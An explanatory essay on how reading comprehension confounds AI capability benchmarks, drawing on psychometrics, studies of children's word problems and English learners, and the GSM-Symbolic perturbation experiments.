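# Separating reading comprehension from the target skill in AI capability evaluations

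## What a test score measures besides the target skill

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers, governments and independent researchers run these evaluations, most of which resemble exams. An evaluator gives a language model a fixed set of questions (a benchmark), marks the answers and reports the percentage correct. People read that percentage as evidence of an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or knowledge of virology, and act on it. For example, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

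Almost every evaluation also tests reading, because the questions nearly always reach the model as written language. A model can fail because it lacks the target skill or because it misread the question. It can also succeed because the wording gave the answer away. Researchers try to separate these causes by rewording the questions, adding irrelevant detail, scoring the reading step separately, or comparing test-takers of matched ability.

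A test might include this word problem: *A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells all but 9. How many rolls does she sell?* The test-taker first has to understand the sentences, including the phrase "all but 9", which a careless reader can take to mean that she sold 9. Then it has to choose the quantities and operations (4 times 12, minus 9) and calculate the answer, 39. Finally, it has to give the answer in a form that the marking scheme accepts. If the marking software accepts only "39", then "thirty-nine rolls" fails.

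The target skill is the ability an evaluation exists to measure. In a test of arithmetic reasoning, it is choosing the right operations and perhaps calculating the result. Everything else the question (or *item*) requires is an auxiliary demand. The comprehension demand is the auxiliary demand of understanding the question well enough to apply the target skill. Real benchmarks mix these demands. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the creators of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, attributed its difficulty to both "reading comprehension" and "logical reasoning", and gave their own model a calculator because they saw arithmetic as a possible confounder.

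### Irrelevant difficulty, irrelevant easiness and narrow tests

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, call the target skill the *construct*. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports treating its scores as a measure of that construct. The American psychologist Samuel Messick gave the standard account of how validity fails. One of the two threats he named in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) is construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that come from factors other than the construct. These other factors can make a test too hard for some people. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that requires too much reading, so poor readers get marks below what they know. These factors can also make a test too easy, when the format contains clues or some test-takers have seen the material before.

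The opposite threat is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the skill. Fixing one problem can easily cause the other. Rewriting the bakery problem as "4 × 12 − 9 = ?" removes the reading, but it also removes the choice of operations, which is most of what people mean by arithmetic *reasoning*.

A longer test does not help. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, has a simple equation that makes the reason plain:

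$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \gamma_j N_i + z_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the response of model $i$ to item $j$, $\theta_i$ is the model's level of the target skill, and $N_i$ is its level of some nuisance ability, such as reading. The weights $\lambda_j$ and $\gamma_j$ are how heavily the item draws on each, and $z_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that item. Adding items averages out $z$ but not $N$, because $N$ affects many items at once. A score of 57% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points on 500 questions and under 1 point on 5,000, but a reading weakness that lowers a model's score by 10 points does so on both. When testers can observe the nuisance, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice list, they can remove its effect by randomising it. They cannot observe reading ability directly, and they cannot separate it from the target skill with a single benchmark.

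*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Examiners refined those exams over decades by observing human candidates. A model may misread a sentence that a medical student reads easily, and the reverse also happens, so an exam's record with people is weak evidence of what it measures in models.

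### Reading times solving

Suppose that a model which misreads a question always gets it wrong. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{read correctly}) \times P(\text{solve, given a correct reading}).$$

Model A reads 95% of the questions correctly and solves 60% of those. Model B reads 60% correctly and solves 95% of those. Both score 57%, so a leaderboard would show a tie, even though A is much better at reading and B is much better at maths. If the questions were reworded so that both models read 98% of them correctly, A would score 59% and B would score 93%.

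The assumption that a misread question is always answered wrong is often false. On a multiple-choice item with four options, a model that has misread the question may still choose the right answer a quarter of the time. That adds about 1 point to A's score and 10 points to B's, so the tie becomes 58% against 67% with no change in skill. In free-response problems, a misreading can also occasionally lead to the right number by accident.

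A tester might estimate the second factor as the share of questions the model evidently read correctly that it also solved. This estimate can be too high, because the questions a model reads correctly may also be easier to solve. Suppose a test has 50 questions in plain wording and 50 in tangled wording. The model reads all 50 plain questions correctly and solves 45, but it reads only 20 of the tangled ones correctly and solves 10. It has solved 55 of the 70 questions it read correctly, or 79%. If the tester supplied a correct reading of every question and the model kept its success rates of 90% on plain questions and 50% on tangled ones, it would solve 45 plain and 25 tangled questions, or 70% of the test.

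*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, bases its design on this distinction between selecting and intervening. It compares a model's ordinary success on a task with its success when testers supply correct results for the prerequisite steps, and when they supply wrong ones. The corresponding intervention for reading would be to give the model a correct interpretation of the question. This estimates the second factor better than selection does, but a restatement clear enough to rule out misreading may also do some of the reasoning. For example, telling a model that 9 of the baker's 48 rolls were left over nearly gives it the subtraction.

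### One number for ability, and why the items matter

Examiners have long used statistical models that treat each answer as a contest between a test-taker and an item. The simplest is the Rasch model, from 1960. If $p$ is the probability that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b.$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes the usual extensions, which let items differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak models and add a minimum chance of success to account for guessing.

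In this model the comprehension demand becomes part of the item's difficulty, $b$. If awkward wording makes an item one unit harder for every model, the 88% model drops to 73% and the 73% model drops to 50%, but the gap between their estimated abilities does not change, so the ranking is not affected. But if the wording is harder for some models than for others, one difficulty per item can no longer describe the data. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning when it occurs between groups matched on ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) handles it by adding a term for the distance between a model and an item in a shared space, so that two models with similar overall performance can do well on different groups of questions.

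The plain Rasch model would give A and B the same ability. Under its assumptions, the number of right answers on a given set of items contains all the information about $\theta$, so it doesn't matter which items a model got right. But if A fails on the hard calculations and B on the tangled sentences, only the pattern of right and wrong answers shows how they differ.

The best argument for publishing results item by item is that a score can measure things besides the target skill. Most leaderboards do not publish item-level results consistently. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for doing so in *Position*, where they compare a benchmark average to an exam average reported without any evidence of how well the questions worked. Exam developers first try their questions on a sample of candidates, then revise or drop the faulty ones. An item is suspect if success on it has little or even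 a negative relation to success on the rest of the test. Such screening seems to work for AI benchmarks too. Stanford AIMS Lab cites work by Truong and colleagues (2025) in which Rasch-based checks flagged suspect items across nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the top 50 were faulty. Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public repository of item-level results. One risk of publication is that questions posted online can end up in training data. A benchmark's owners could release the marks without the question text, but then outsiders could not check whether the wording was to blame.

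### What benchmark designers do now

The review by Bean and colleagues gives the fullest picture of current practice. It narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark, and 29 experts coded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was measuring. Of these benchmarks, 21.1% added an auxiliary demand by requiring, for at least some items, output formats that can themselves be hard for models, such as structured data files. This figure does not measure how much the formats lower scores. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The decimals in these percentages deserve some scepticism, because when second reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review stops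 at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

Its advice is to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". In practice, that means testing the auxiliary skills separately, adjusting the main score for them, and letting models retry when they get only the format wrong. For Model B, dividing 57% by 60% recovers the 95%, provided that misreading a question always produces a wrong answer and that the misread questions are no harder to solve than the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) instead uses statistics to estimate underlying capabilities from many benchmarks together. Those estimates predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws (the regular relation between a model's size and its performance).

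All of this presupposes that somebody has decided what the phenomenon is, and for reading that is where people disagree.

### Whether reading belongs to the skill

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system knows or can compute, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to AI using examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats unsupported, which suggests that their clumsiness was hiding what they knew. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language. He still never acquired its syntax, and this failure was more informative because his vocal tract could not explain it.

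Some would say that reading is part of the target skill, because a model that fails when a question is reworded doesn't have the skill. Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This supports the view that reading is part of the skill, since a model that subtracts 9 from 48 only when the question is phrased in a familiar way does not seem reliable. But the definition can also support treating reading as separate, since a model that misread the problem arguably tried to solve a different problem.

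The opposing view treats reading as only a means of reaching the target skill. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for taking every failure as proof that the competence is missing. They call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the skill being tested. One of their examples is Hu and Frank's work on grammar. Models often did worse when asked outright whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence than when the researchers checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. The direct question also tests the ability to comment on grammar, which is separate from the ability to track it. Other obstacles lie outside the question, such as a limit on how much text a model may generate before it answers, or interference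 from a second mechanism inside the network.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that shows how hard the independence condition is to apply. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter puzzles (if ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?). Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Both sides accept that performance dropped, but they disagree about whether counting is part of analogy, and more data of the same kind would not settle that. Researchers can, however, test whether the failure goes away when the model gets help with the counting. If the failure persists,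 as Nim's did, the auxiliary demand is no longer a good explanation for it.

A third answer is that it depends on the claim the score has to support. In Messick's account, the reading in a test is relevant if the aim is to predict success at work that needs both reading and subject knowledge, and it becomes a contaminant only when someone interprets the score as subject knowledge alone. Salaudeen and colleagues build a framework on this idea. Success on Mathematical Olympiad problems, for example, is reasonable evidence that a model can solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. For the bakery problem, the reading should be taken out of the score if the claim is "this model can do two-step arithmetic", but left in, along with the misleading phrases, if the claim is "this model can answer customers' questions about their orders".

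Not every theorist accepts that validity is a property of claims. Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid if the construct exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores, regardless of what anyone claims about those scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favors an older approach, in which a construct gets its meaning from its predicted relations to other measures. The claim-based view still seems the most useful in practice, because an evaluator can act on it by writing down the claim and then deciding which demands to remove from the test. The order matters because evaluators who see a low score first will be tempted to define the skill to suit their view of the model, excluding reading if they are sympathetic and including it if they are hostile.

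## School mathematics tests and pupils still learning English

Psychologists tried to separate children's reading from their arithmetic decades before anyone gave language models word problems. Some changed the wording of a problem and counted how many more children solved it. Examiners can rarely experiment on a live test, so they developed a statistical method that compares pupils from different groups who have the same overall score.

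### Right answers to misread problems

Hudson (1983) told nursery school children a story about 5 birds and 3 worms. When he asked how many more birds there were than worms, 17% of them answered correctly. When he asked how many birds would not get a worm, 83% did. The quantities and the answer are the same in both versions, but the 66-point difference may come from the second question being easier to solve as well as easier to understand than "how many more". Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, point out that the second question suggests pairing each bird with a worm and counting the birds left over, which is easier for a beginner than subtracting.

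Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988), in *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, compared story problems with bare sums. In one type of problem, Mary has 6 marbles, John has 2, and the question is how many John has "less than Mary". Koedinger and Nathan report that first-graders got 27% of these problems right, compared with 100% for 6 − 2. Of the 18 problem types, 14 were harder as stories than as sums, and the other four were equally hard in both forms.

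As with the bakery problem, a bare sum removes the choice of operation as well as the reading, so Cummins and colleagues looked for the misreading itself. They asked children to recall each problem, either before or after solving it, and to supply the missing question for an incomplete one. Children who solved a problem tended to recall its structure accurately, and the wrong answers were correct solutions to the problems as the children had misunderstood them. For example, a child who takes "John has 3 more marbles than Mary" to mean "John has 3 marbles" will answer 3, which is correct for that reading. Recall is imperfect evidence of reading, however, because a child who cannot grasp the idea of a difference between two sets may also struggle to remember a sentence about one. Weak mathematics could then cause both the poor recall and the wrong answer.

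Smaller changes of wording make a cleaner test. LeBlanc and Weber-Russell, in *Making Mathematical Connections Through Natural Language*, discuss a problem in which Kathy and Jacob have 8 soda cans altogether, Kathy has 5 soda cans, and the child has to work out how many Jacob has. The most likely wrong answer is 13, which comes from adding the two numbers. In one set of results, 30% of first-graders solved problems of this type in the usual wording, and 85% did when "altogether" was left out and 5 "of them" were described as Kathy's. The final question and the subtraction are the same in both versions, and the new wording helps only by making it explicit that the 5 cans are part of the 8.

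LeBlanc and Weber-Russell also wrote a computer program that reads such problems sentence by sentence. It counts how many things a reader must hold in memory and how many unstated links the reader must infer. The sum of the two counts accounted for 54% to 72% of the variation in difficulty across the 18 problem types, depending on the grade. This is suggestive at best, because there were only 18 data points per grade. The program also predicted that 94% of first-graders would solve the soda can problem if the text kept "altogether" and added "of them", but another group of researchers had observed 57%.

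Mathematical notation also has to be read, so an evaluator who replaces a word problem with an equation may only be replacing one comprehension demand with another. Koedinger and Nathan gave beginning algebra students the same problems in three forms: as stories (a waiter adds his tips to his wages), as sentences about an unnamed number, and as equations. The second form has words but no story, which separates the effect of the familiar setting from that of ordinary language. The students did better on the stories than on the equations, although most of the 67 high school teachers in an earlier survey had predicted the opposite. Koedinger and Nathan concluded that the setting alone did not explain the difference, and that the students had trouble understanding the symbols.

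Children can also get the right answer with very little reading. School problems use stock words, such as "left" for subtraction and "each" for multiplication, and a pupil who relies on these will often be right. *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015) describes a study that told 97 first- and second-graders there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the children calculated an answer from the two numbers.

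### Trials of simplified test questions

Pupils who are still learning English score lower on average in American mathematics tests than fluent speakers. In *The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests*, Abedi and Lord (2001) tried to find out how much the English in the questions contributes to this gap. They took word problems from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's testing programme, and simplified the language while keeping the mathematics. They replaced unfamiliar non-mathematical words, made passive verbs active, and shortened long noun phrases. They also removed or split up conditional and relative clauses, simplified the phrasing of questions, and made abstract settings more concrete.

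In one study, 1,174 eighth-graders (about 13 years old) answered mathematics problems in both original and simplified wording. They scored slightly higher on the simplified problems. English learners benefited more than fluent speakers, and pupils in low-level and average mathematics classes benefited more than those in advanced classes.

Comparing how much each group gains from simpler wording is more informative than measuring the overall gain. Suppose simplification raises English learners' scores from 40% to 46% and fluent speakers' scores from 60% to 61%. The original wording was then lowering the learners' scores by about 5 points more than the fluent speakers'. If both groups had gained 6 points, the test would have become easier without narrowing the gap between them. Researchers who study test accommodations (changes such as simpler English, glossaries or extra time) use this comparison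 in their criteria. According to TIE, a publication for teachers at international schools, they call an accommodation effective if it improves the scores of the pupils who receive it, and valid if it leaves the scores of pupils who do not need it unchanged.

That standard of validity seems too strict for simplified wording. Many fluent speakers are weak readers, and a convoluted sentence in a mathematics test is as irrelevant to measuring their mathematics as it is to measuring a recent immigrant's. This may partly explain the gains in Abedi and Lord's lower mathematics classes. When fluent speakers gain, the simplified version may have removed an irrelevant burden for them too, or it may have given away some of the mathematics, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

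In *Impact of Selected Background Variables on Students' NAEP Math Performance*, Abedi, Lord and Hofstetter (1998) tested 1,394 eighth-graders at schools with many Spanish speakers. Within each class, they randomly handed out booklets in the original English, simplified English or Spanish, all with the same mathematics. Both English learners and fluent speakers did best in simplified English and worst in Spanish. They may have done worst in Spanish because many had probably learned their mathematics in English. Only 34% of the simplified items differed significantly in difficulty from the originals, so test-writers cannot assume that simpler wording makes a question easier.

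The research organisation WestEd is more confident about its own trial. WestEd's *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* reports that simpler language helped English learners understand the mathematics in the questions, and that the test therefore measured their skills more accurately. The second claim needs more support than the first, because any easier test produces higher scores. The claim about accuracy would be stronger if the new scores agreed better with other evidence of what the pupils can do, such as their work in class.

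Reviews that pool many trials have found modest effects:

- Li and Suen, in *The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners*, put the average benefit of all accommodations together at 0.157 standard deviations. That would move a typical English learner from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of English learners. Of the characteristics they examined, only the pupils' proficiency in English helped to explain why results differed between studies.
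- Kieffer and colleagues (2009) combined 38 tests of effectiveness with 23,999 participants, all from large-scale mathematics and science testing, as TIE reports. Only English dictionaries and glossaries had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. Simplified English did not.
- Pennock-Roman and Rivera (2011) covered 14 studies up to 2005, according to WestEd's *Summary of Literature on Empirical Studies of the Validity and Effectiveness*. They found a very small average benefit from plain English, with signs of a larger one for pupils whose English was at an intermediate level.
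- Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez (2020), in *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?*, found no type of accommodation with an effect they could statistically distinguish from zero.

These effects are very small next to Hudson's 66 points. Professional examiners had already edited the items in most of these trials, and 13-year-olds know what "how many more" means, so there was less for a rewrite to fix. Pupils also still had to read the simplified items in English. A pupil who has spent two years following lessons in a language they barely understood will have missed some mathematics, and rewording the test cannot make up for that. Kieffer's group suggested another reason, that academic language may be a necessary part of doing mathematics and science at school. If that is right, some of the reading belongs to the target skill and test-writers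 should not try to remove it.

### Comparing pupils who have the same score

Testing agencies cannot run a rewording trial for each of their thousands of items, but they have every pupil's answers. Comparing the percentages of English learners and fluent speakers who got an item right would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in mathematics as well as in English. Analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) therefore matches pupils on ability, usually by total test score, and checks whether English learners do better or worse on an item than fluent speakers with the same score.

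Here are invented results on two items for 600 fluent speakers and 600 English learners, grouped into three bands by total test score. The fluent speakers do equally well on both items.

| Total score | Fluent speakers right (each item) | English learners right, item 1 | English learners right, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 100 | 90 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Middle | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
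| High | 270 of 300 | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| All | 420 of 600 (70%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 230 of 600 (38%) |

Item 1 has a raw gap of 20 percentage points but no DIF. The two groups do equally well in each band (30%, 60% and 90%), and the gap exists only because a larger share of the English learners are in the low band. The English learners do worse on item 2 in every band.

To measure how much worse the English learners do, the analyst makes a two-by-two table for each band, with the groups as rows and right or wrong as columns. On item 2 in the middle band, 120 fluent speakers are right and 80 are wrong, so their odds of being right are 1.5. Among the English learners, 90 are right and 110 are wrong, so their odds are 0.82. Dividing 1.5 by 0.82 gives an odds ratio of 1.83.

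The next step is to pool the bands into a single odds ratio, $\alpha$. Analysts use a formula that Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give it in this form, with slightly different symbols:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k R_{1k}F_{0k}/n_k}{\sum_k F_{1k}R_{0k}/n_k}$$

$R_{1k}$ and $R_{0k}$ are the numbers in band $k$ of the reference group (here the fluent speakers) who got the item right and wrong. $F_{1k}$ and $F_{0k}$ are the same for the focal group, the English learners, and $n_k$ is the number of pupils in the band. Every band in the example has 400 pupils, so for item 2

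$$\alpha = \frac{18 + 33 + 13.5}{10.5 + 18 + 6} = \frac{64.5}{34.5} \approx 1.87.$$

For item 1 the top and bottom are both 46.5, and $\alpha$ is exactly 1.

The last step converts the odds ratio to the delta scale, on which the American testing organisation ETS expresses the difficulty of items:

$$\text{MH D-DIF} = -2.35\,\ln\alpha.$$

Item 1 gets 0 and item 2 gets −1.47. A negative value means that the item favours the reference group. ETS sorts items into classes by the absolute value of this number. Class A (negligible DIF) is anything below 1 or not significantly different from zero. Class C (large) requires a value of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1. Class B is everything in between. Item 2 has a standard error of about 0.34, so its value is significantly different from zero but below 1.5, which puts it in class B. If half of the fluent speakers in a band get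 an item right, a value of −1 means that about 40% of the English learners in that band do, and −1.5 means about 35%.

Maeda and Lu say the method needs hundreds and perhaps thousands of test-takers in each group for each item. This is a serious obstacle to running the same analysis on groups of language models.

### A reading burden that every item shares

The method's main weakness is that the total score also depends on reading. Suppose that the English on a mathematics test makes every item one unit harder for English learners under the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. A learner with a mathematical ability of 1 then has the same chance on every item as a fluent speaker with an ability of 0. The two get similar totals, so the analysis puts them in the same band, where they do equally well on every item. It therefore flags no items, even though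 the test understates every English learner's mathematical ability.

The results are stranger if only half of the items are wordy. Suppose the wordy items are one unit harder for English learners, and the rest, which are bare calculations, are no harder. An English learner then has to be about half a unit better at mathematics than a fluent speaker to get the same total score. Within a score band, English learners therefore do worse than fluent speakers on the wordy items and better on the bare ones. On the delta scale, the wordy items are at about −1.2 and the bare ones at about +1.2. Given enough pupils, the analysis would put both halves in class B, as though the bare calculations were unfair to fluent speakers.

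DIF analysis thus shows whether an item's reading burden is heavier or lighter than the test's average, but not how heavy that average is. Analysts often remove the flagged items from the matching score and rerun the analysis. This works when a few items are faulty, but not when all the items share the fault. It would be better to match pupils on a measure of mathematics that does not depend on their English, if one existed. The low scores on the Spanish booklets suggest that even a test in the pupils' first language would have its own reading burden.

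Rewording trials do not have this problem, because random assignment makes the groups comparable without matching on scores. If every item carries the same burden and the rewording removes it, English learners will gain on every item. However, a trial can only detect the part of the burden that the rewording removes.

### Flagged items that test a second skill

A flagged item is not necessarily unfair. Shealy and Stout, two psychometricians writing in the early 1990s, explained DIF as the effect of a second ability. Suppose that the log-odds of success on item $j$ are

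$$\lambda_j\theta + \gamma_j N - b_j,$$

where $\theta$ is the target skill, $N$ is now any second ability, the weights $\lambda_j$ and $\gamma_j$ work as before, and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. Between two groups of pupils with the same $\theta$, the average log-odds differ by $\gamma_j$ times the difference in their average $N$. So an item shows DIF only if it draws on the second ability and the matched groups differ in that ability.

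Reading is a second ability of this kind, but so are many skills that examiners test on purpose. Suppose a mathematics test has 40 algebra items and 5 geometry items, and one group of pupils has had more geometry lessons. Among pupils with the same total score, that group will do better on the geometry items. The analysis may flag all five, although they are good items and geometry is in the syllabus. Someone has to decide whether the second ability belongs in the test, because that can't be determined from the statistics.

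Maeda and Lu tried to identify these second abilities from the words in the items. They used 42,180 items from state English and mathematics tests, answered by pupils in grades 3 to 11 between 2013 and 2023. For each of eight pairs of groups, they trained DeBERTa, a language model, to predict from an item's text whether it would favour one group over the other. They then used SHAP, a technique that divides a prediction into contributions from individual words.

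On items the model had not seen in training, it explained between 4% and 32% of the variance in DIF ($R^2$ of .04 to .32). It did best on the comparison of girls with boys and worst on the comparison of Native American with white pupils. In the latter comparison, the DIF values had an average standard error of 0.47 and a standard deviation of only 0.40, so most of their variation was noise.

Many of the words the technique picked out were about the subject matter. "Narrator", "summarize" and "evidence" were associated with items that favoured girls, and "multiplication", "equation" and "quotient" with items that favoured Black pupils over white pupils with the same score. Maeda and Lu think most of this DIF reflects parts of the syllabus that the examiners meant to test. For example, girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Writing items are a minority of the English test,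 so they get flagged, while the boys' corresponding advantage is spread across all the other items and is too small on each to be noticed. This may also explain why panels of reviewers so often fail to agree on which phrase in a flagged item is responsible.

This result may not generalise to other tests, because the item-writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias, so little obviously irrelevant wording was left when Maeda and Lu started. Some of the remaining words have nothing to do with any syllabus. The names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour white pupils, and words like "a" and "two" look like noise.

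The result for English learners is the most relevant here but also the least clear. DIF varied more between English learners and other pupils than between any other pair of groups, and most of that variation was too large to be noise, yet the model explained only 8% of it. One likely reason is that Maeda and Lu had to leave out the reading and listening passages, which were too long for the model. This affected 37% of the items and removed the longest stretches of English from an analysis meant to show where the English mattered.

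The words that favoured fluent speakers included "read", "sentence", "word" and "meaning", which probably come from the English tests, where reading is the target skill. "Mean" is also on the list, and could come from a question about averages or one about what a word means. Maeda and Lu warn that such associations are not causes. If one group is better at reading stories, an instruction to read a story will predict DIF, but deleting the instruction will not change the DIF. To find out whether a flagged phrase makes an item hard, someone has to reword the item and give it to pupils again.

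## Grade-school maths problems with changed numbers and an irrelevant clause

Rewording a school test item and trying it on enough pupils takes months. A language model can answer thousands of altered items in a day, so researchers can test many more changes. Most of this work starts from GSM8K, whose 1,319 test problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Some researchers change only the numbers in a problem, while others add a *distractor*, a statement that doesn't affect the answer, to the original problem.

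Changing the numbers and adding an irrelevant clause test different things, but much of the public argument has treated the two results as one. New numbers don't make a problem harder to read, so a lower score should come from harder arithmetic or from a model that had memorised the original problem. An irrelevant clause leaves the correct calculation unchanged but makes the problem harder to read, because the model has to work out which of the stated facts matter.

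*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes an early distractor experiment in which Shi and colleagues (2023) added unnecessary sentences to GSM8K problems. A single sentence was enough to lower scores substantially, even on problems that the models solved in their original form. Worked examples containing irrelevant facts, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, and taking the most common of several sampled answers each made the models more robust. GSM-Plus, a 2024 benchmark, used distractors that stayed on the topic of the problem, which also lowered the scores of larger and more advanced models.

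Testing a model only on altered versions of problems it has already solved slightly exaggerates how much the distractor lowers its accuracy. If the model had a 90% chance of solving each problem, it would fail about 10% of the altered versions even if the distractor had no effect.

### One hundred templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known experiment of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates by marking the names and numbers that could change. They gave each number a range of values and added conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. They generated 50 variants from each template, treated the resulting 5,000 problems as 50 tests of 100 questions each, and ran them on 25 models. Every prompt began with eight solved examples and asked the model to think step by step.

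They also made harder versions by adding clauses that do affect the answer. In one problem about the cost of a phone call, the first extra clause lowers the rate after 25 minutes, and the second gives a 25% discount on bills above $10.

A further version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. (A "no-op" is a computer instruction that has no effect.) In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Asked how many kiwis he has, o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185 instead of 190.

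Here are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models. All the scores except those on the original problems are averages over the 50 tests.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New numbers and names | Plus two relevant clauses | Plus one irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
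| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers and names lowered these models' scores by a few points at most, while adding the irrelevant clause lowered them by 15 to 63 points. The often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is Phi-3-mini's fall, in percentage points, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%, and a few of those points come from the new numbers. The fairer baseline is each model's score on the templates without the clause, which gives drops of 62.7 points for Phi-3-mini, 31.8 for GPT-4o and 15.3 for o1-preview.

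The extra length of the problems does not explain this. Adding two relevant clauses lowered GPT-4o's score by 7 points, while adding a single irrelevant one lowered it by 32. o1-preview did slightly better with the two relevant clauses than without them. The failure in these stronger models was specific to information they should not have used.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate the reasoning steps in their training data. They said that GSM-NoOp exposes a critical flaw in the models' ability to pick out relevant information. They concluded a little more cautiously that the models' reasoning may be "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning".

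They based this conclusion on four results together: the lower scores with new numbers, the spread of scores across the 50 tests, the steeper decline as problems got longer, and the effect of the irrelevant clause. The results with new numbers are the weakest evidence.

### How much the new numbers matter

Phi-3.5-mini's best score on the 50 tests was about 15 points above its worst, although the tests differed only in their names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that the scores varied at all. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) replied that we should expect this much variation from chance. If a model has an 82% chance of getting each question right, its scores on 100-question tests have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and its best score on 50 such tests would typically be about 17 points above its worst.

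In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues rejected the comparison with chance. They argued that a system which understood a problem would get every version of it right, and one which didn't would get every version wrong. This argument is most persuasive when only the names change, because the arithmetic is identical. Gemma2-9b sometimes solved an original problem and failed a copy with different names, which shows that something irrelevant affected its answer. But people make slips too, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, and an occasional slip doesn't show whether the model misread the sentence or reasoned badly about it.

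Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether each model did worse on the variants than on the 100 originals. Only three of the 25 did significantly worse, and one did significantly better. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Two of those four significant results probably come from a copying error. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, each of five models has the same score and standard deviation on the variants as its instruction-tuned version (the same model trained further to follow instructions). Two of the five are Gemma-7b, which seemed to fall from 50% to 25.6%, and Llama3-8b, which seemed to rise from 61% to 74.6%. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran both models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7b hardly changed (48.0% to 47.7%), and Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

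Changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. One template asks how many bouncy balls a child received, given the numbers of other toys and the total. In the original problem the total is 62 and the answer is 14. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the answer from between 85 and 200, so it could never produce the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers of about the original size, and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. For Llama3-8b-instruct the difference was under 1 percentage point.

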